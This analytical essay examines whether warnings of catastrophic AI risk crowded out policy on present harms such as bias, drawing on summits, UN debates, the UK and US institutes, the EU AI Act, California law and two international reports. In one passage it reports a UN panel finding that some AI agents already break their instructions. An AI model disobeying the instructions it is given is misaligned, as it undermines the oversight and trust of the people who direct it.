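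Public funders are a better place to look for a shift in money from fairness to safety, because one agency may fund both. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation and Amazon set up a three-year programme on fairness in AI, with $10 million from each. In 2023 the foundation opened a $20 million programme on the safety of systems that learn, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. The order of the programmes and their similar budgets are only weak evidence that safety replaced fairness, because the fairness programme was due to end anyway and the private contribution may have been available only for safety. The agency's records of what else it considered funding in 2023 would be better evidence.

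## Which harms laws, summits and public institutes cover

Public bodies leave better records than foundations do, because they publish agendas, remits and laws, often with reasons. If talk of catastrophe crowds out policy work on present harms, those records should show the same institution doing less on present harms and more on catastrophic risk, with minutes, budgets or instructions that connect the two changes. If both kinds of work shrink, something else is probably the cause, and if both grow, nothing has been crowded out. Ministers rarely write down that they dropped one subject to make room for another, so a case that fails this test may still involve some distraction.

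### From Bletchley to the Security Council

Critics often cite the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. The UK government's programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists four roundtables on risk for the first day. Three covered misuse (including biological and cyber risks), unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control, respectively. The fourth covered elections, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. Four more roundtables dealt with making frontier AI safer, so bias was one of five topics in one of the eight roundtables.

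The UK government explained this choice in an introduction to the summit, where it wrote that misinformation, bias and mass automation were "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country at home. It named the OECD and the Council of Europe, among others, and its own white paper on AI regulation. In an open letter reported by Computer Weekly, more than 100 trade unions and civil-society organisations called the summit a "missed opportunity" because it favoured speculative risks over existing harms and excluded workers.

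The international half of the government's answer was reasonable. The Council of Europe completed its convention on AI and human rights the following year, and Britain signed it. The domestic half was weaker, because the white paper proposed no new law and asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles. The government held a summit and set up a new research institute in response to worries about runaway AI, but it addressed harms such as biased hiring software only through guidance for regulators.

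Even so, Bletchley does not show that attention to catastrophic risk crowded out work on present harms, because the summit was new and had no earlier work on discrimination to cut. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* says that the summit brought long-term risks to the forefront, but the UK government's chair's statement also records substantive discussion of AI's wider effects on society. A record of officials leaving work on bias to prepare the summit would be better evidence of crowding out, but none seems to be public.

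The range of harms the UN Security Council covers is easier to check because it has debated AI several times. In September 2025 its speakers raised a wide range of them. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that António Guterres warned of autonomous weapons, disinformation and the concentration of technological power. WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* reports that Somalia's president spoke of "digital colonialism", and that Algeria's foreign minister said only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the rules AI requires.

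The Council met again to discuss AI on 23 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face breach. The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio, who told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent" (Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). Amodei warned of biological weapons and of losing control of advanced models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

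In IPS Journal, Gabriela Ramos, who formerly led UNESCO's work on AI ethics, criticised the meeting. She wrote that the briefing left out AI's impact on work and inequality, which already affects people's lives and can be as serious as losing control of AI agents. Apart from the member states' own representatives, none of the speakers was a woman or came from civil society or the Global South. She pointed out that the Council could have invited Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel with Bengio.

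Her criticism fits the guests better than the whole session. The Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the same meeting that new technology must not reproduce the economic imbalances of earlier decades, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). In the General Assembly's debate that month, many delegations asked who benefits from AI and who bears the risks.

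The distraction hypothesis predicts the change in emphasis between 2025 and 2026. But the break-ins had just given the Council an urgent reason to discuss loss of control, and it soon returned to other subjects. On 24 November it discussed AI in targeting, drones and disinformation, and Guterres said that "killer robots must have no place in our future" (Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026)). Ramos herself offers another explanation for the missing subjects. The Council's mandate is peace and security, and many members said it should not intrude on the work of other UN agencies. With that mandate, the Council would probably neglect wage theft by management software even if nobody were concerned about superintelligence.

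Mohamed (2026), in *Strategic Blindness at UNGA 81*, complained more broadly that women's rights had lost attention to "super intelligence" and killer robots at the General Assembly. If she is right, a comparison of AI harms would miss some of the subjects that lost attention, because they had nothing to do with AI.

Ramos does not want governments to do less about catastrophic risk. She thinks the institution in the Norwegian-Finnish call should also keep mandatory risk registers, and that independent evaluations should consider AI's effects on people. She recommends that the institution's technical body follow the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, whose members approve country assessments by "consensus minus one", so that a country cannot block a report on itself. This would avoid the vetoes that hamper the Security Council, at least for countries that agreed to join.

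### A British institute changes its remit

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, mainly to test frontier models. The founding plan also mentioned biased outputs and discrimination, and in February 2024 the institute reported that image generators could produce racially biased results. On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

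This case comes closest to passing the test, because the government dropped bias and gave priority to more serious subjects in the same announcement. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which had long worked on discrimination by AI, was alarmed that bias was now explicitly outside the remit.

The rest of the announcement makes the case less clear. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". If so, it was already doing little about bias. He also gave it a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on present harms such as fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse, so the institute took on other present harms when it dropped bias. The announcement was mostly about criminals and hostile states, and much less about AI that escapes human control.

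National security explains the institute's new remit better than talk of catastrophe does. Kyle announced the remit during the Munich Security Conference, and the institute's new partners included the Home Office and the defence ministry's laboratory. Talk of catastrophe may still have made it easier to rank risks by seriousness and put bias near the bottom.

Neither explanation accounts for the odd phrase about freedom of speech. Party politics seems a more likely reason for it. Three days earlier in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had said he was not there to talk about AI safety. He promised that American AI would be free from ideological bias and never restrict free speech. Britain wanted good relations with the new administration, and the phrase would have reassured it. But no published document shows that Kyle had this in mind, so the argument rests on timing, as Kayser-Bril's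 argument about the European Commission does.

Changes at the American institute support the political explanation. In March 2025, Wired reported that new instructions to the US AI Safety Institute's research partners had dropped both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and added work on "ideological bias". In June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If fear of catastrophe had been displacing fairness, the emphasis on safety should have grown, but the administration removed both terms.

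### Laws in Washington, Brussels and California

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered both catastrophic risks and present harms. It required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to report their plans and safety test results to the government. It also directed agencies to address discrimination by AI in housing, public benefits and criminal justice, as well as AI's effects on workers. The American government therefore expanded its work on both kinds of harm in the year when warnings of extinction from AI first became common.

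Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later he issued his own, which called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Under his AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government's standards agency was to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk, and the renamed institute was to test frontier models for risks to national security. Catastrophic risk thus partly returned to federal policy as a matter of national security, without a similar return for discrimination in Biden's sense.

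In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. As in Britain, efforts against present harms that the police deal with kept their political support, while efforts against discrimination lost it. The idea that catastrophic risks compete with present harms as a group does not predict that split.

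The European Union's AI Act looks at first more like a case of catastrophic risks crowding out present harms. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, changed several of the Act's dates.

| Part of the AI Act | Main harms | Original start | Present start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | For the largest models, weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control | August 2026 | August 2026 |
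| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | Discrimination and wrongful decisions | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Injury | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI-made intimate imagery without consent and child sexual abuse material | Sexual abuse | Not in the original Act | December 2026 |

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that neglect the risk of their models helping someone build a biological weapon. The duties meant to protect job applicants from biased hiring software do not apply until December 2027, although older anti-discrimination laws still do. A critic could fairly say that the EU put catastrophic risks first.

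But the Commission said it wanted the delay because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and because it wanted to reduce the burden on European business. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties and the rules for general-purpose models, so they were not trying to trade one for the other. They got a delay only for the high-risk duties, probably because those affect a great many employers, banks and public authorities. The rules for general-purpose models affect far fewer companies, and the Commission already had a code of practice for them.

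It may also have been politically easier to postpone rules on hiring software than rules on biological weapons. If so, catastrophic-risk framing had some influence on which rules survived, though it did not create the demand for a delay. The Commission's public reasons don't confirm this. The new ban also fits poorly with a general retreat from regulating present harms. It followed public anger early in 2026 over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which people had used to undress women and children in photographs.

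California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's frontier AI law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Two weeks after signing that law, Newsom signed one addressing another present harm, from companion chatbots, but vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers.

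Newsom said he vetoed the workers' bill because it was too broad and would burden businesses that used harmless tools. He did not say that the frontier law had made it unnecessary. California also took up legislation on automated firing again in 2026, so the frontier law had not stopped legislators from considering the subject. Critics may still cite the contrast between the frontier law and the veto as evidence that catastrophic-risk framing distracts from present harms.

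By the end of 2025, more than 40 American states had passed laws on deepfakes, while only California and New York had laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Colorado had the only broad state law on discrimination by AI. Legislators clearly had time for present harms but spent much of it on deepfakes. These counts give only a rough picture, because a short amendment to a state's criminal code takes much less work to pass than a system of audits for hiring software.

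### What the two scientific reports cover

The assessment bodies that inform these governments also choose which harms to cover. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues explain that rigorous analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high, and that the narrower report complements the work of the UN's scientific panel. The table compares the report's coverage with that of the panel's first report, *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026).

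| Harm | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 8 pages | Shares a two-page section on AI agents and part of the security section |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 7 pages | Brief mentions and an entry under evidence gaps |
| Cyberattacks | 7 pages | A case study of more than a page, and shorter passages |
| Influence and manipulation | 7 pages | Much of two sections, on shared reality and on democracy |
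| Loss of human autonomy | 7 pages | Part of a section on culture, autonomy and children |
| Scams, sexual deepfakes and other criminal content | 5 pages | Passages on children's and women's rights |
| Unreliable systems | 5 pages | Passages throughout, with a one-page explanation of factual errors |
| Effects on jobs | 5 pages | Part of a short section on the economy |
| Bias and discrimination | No section | Short passages in several sections |
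| Environmental damage | No section | One long paragraph and an entry under evidence gaps |

Bengio and colleagues devote 51 pages to their eight subjects. Loss of control and biological and chemical weapons account for 15 of these, or 29 per cent. Adding cyberattacks, which are both a present harm and a possible catastrophe, raises the share to 43 per cent. The report therefore covers much more than catastrophes, even after the change of scope. Page counts are a crude measure, though, since a subject may need more space only because the evidence on it is complicated.

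The UN report has more about people whom AI already harms. It cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images manipulated into sexual deepfakes. It also describes a translation program that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The report covers catastrophic risks too. The panel writes that some AI agents already break instructions and that there are no scientific guarantees that agents will follow them.

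The *International AI Safety Report* stopped covering bias, a present harm, and gave its focus on the frontier as the reason. This meets part of the test for crowding out. Whether readers lose anything depends on how well the UN panel covers the subjects left to it. Its coverage so far is uneven. The panel's preliminary report discusses privacy and discrimination briefly in several places and mentions copyright only in passing. The full report due in 2027 may fill some of these gaps. If it doesn't, the division of labour will have left some present harms without a thorough international assessment.

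The evidence on jobs is mixed. The UN report cites a study in which employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 15 per cent relative to others. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

Neither report has a section on military AI. The General Assembly limited the UN panel to non-military uses, so it could not assess the weapons and targeting systems that Guterres spoke about in November. This may be the largest gap, because such systems can already help kill people and could also contribute to a catastrophe. The states that wrote the panel's mandate created the gap, and fear of extinction had no obvious part in their decision.

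### Lobbying, competitiveness and other explanations

Competitiveness is the strongest rival explanation for gaps in protection. If governments weaken rules because they fear falling behind, they should weaken rules on both present and catastrophic harms. Trump's revocation of Biden's order fits this prediction. So does Britain's record, since the present government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models but had not introduced a bill two years later. European legislators postponed only rules on high-risk uses, so competitiveness alone does not explain their decision.

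Colorado is a useful comparison because it had a law on AI discrimination but no competing law on frontier AI. The legislature passed the discrimination law in May 2024, to take effect in February 2026. Businesses complained about the cost, and in August 2025 legislators postponed it to the end of June 2026. Laws on present harms can evidently be delayed for reasons unrelated to talk of extinction, so a delay is not in itself a sign of distraction, though one state is not enough to establish how often this happens.

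Documents that TIME published in June 2023 show that OpenAI told European officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. This is good evidence that the company wanted fewer legal duties for a product it was already selling, but not that talk of extinction helped its lobbying succeed, since OpenAI made the argument months before the public warnings of 2023.

Companies have also lobbied against rules on catastrophic risk. A company that wants as little regulation as possible can oppose these rules as well as rules on present harms. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the general-purpose models at the centre of the EU negotiations, after the French company Mistral had campaigned against them. American technology companies fought the California bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

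These explanations can work together. A lobbyist may ask for a delay on grounds of cost, and a minister may agree more readily because he thinks other risks are more urgent. Researchers studying one decision can find out whether that happened if they have the minister's emails or the successive drafts. But they cannot find out how many rules on hiring software would exist if nobody had warned of extinction, because they cannot observe Europe or California without those warnings.

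For the British institute, the missing records are the number of staff on each team before and after February 2025 and the drafts of the sentence that excluded bias. If researchers moved from work on discrimination to work on weapons, and an official justified the move by the danger of a catastrophe, the case would pass the whole test. If the drafts show that someone added the words about bias and free speech after Vance's speech in Paris, diplomacy would be the better explanation.
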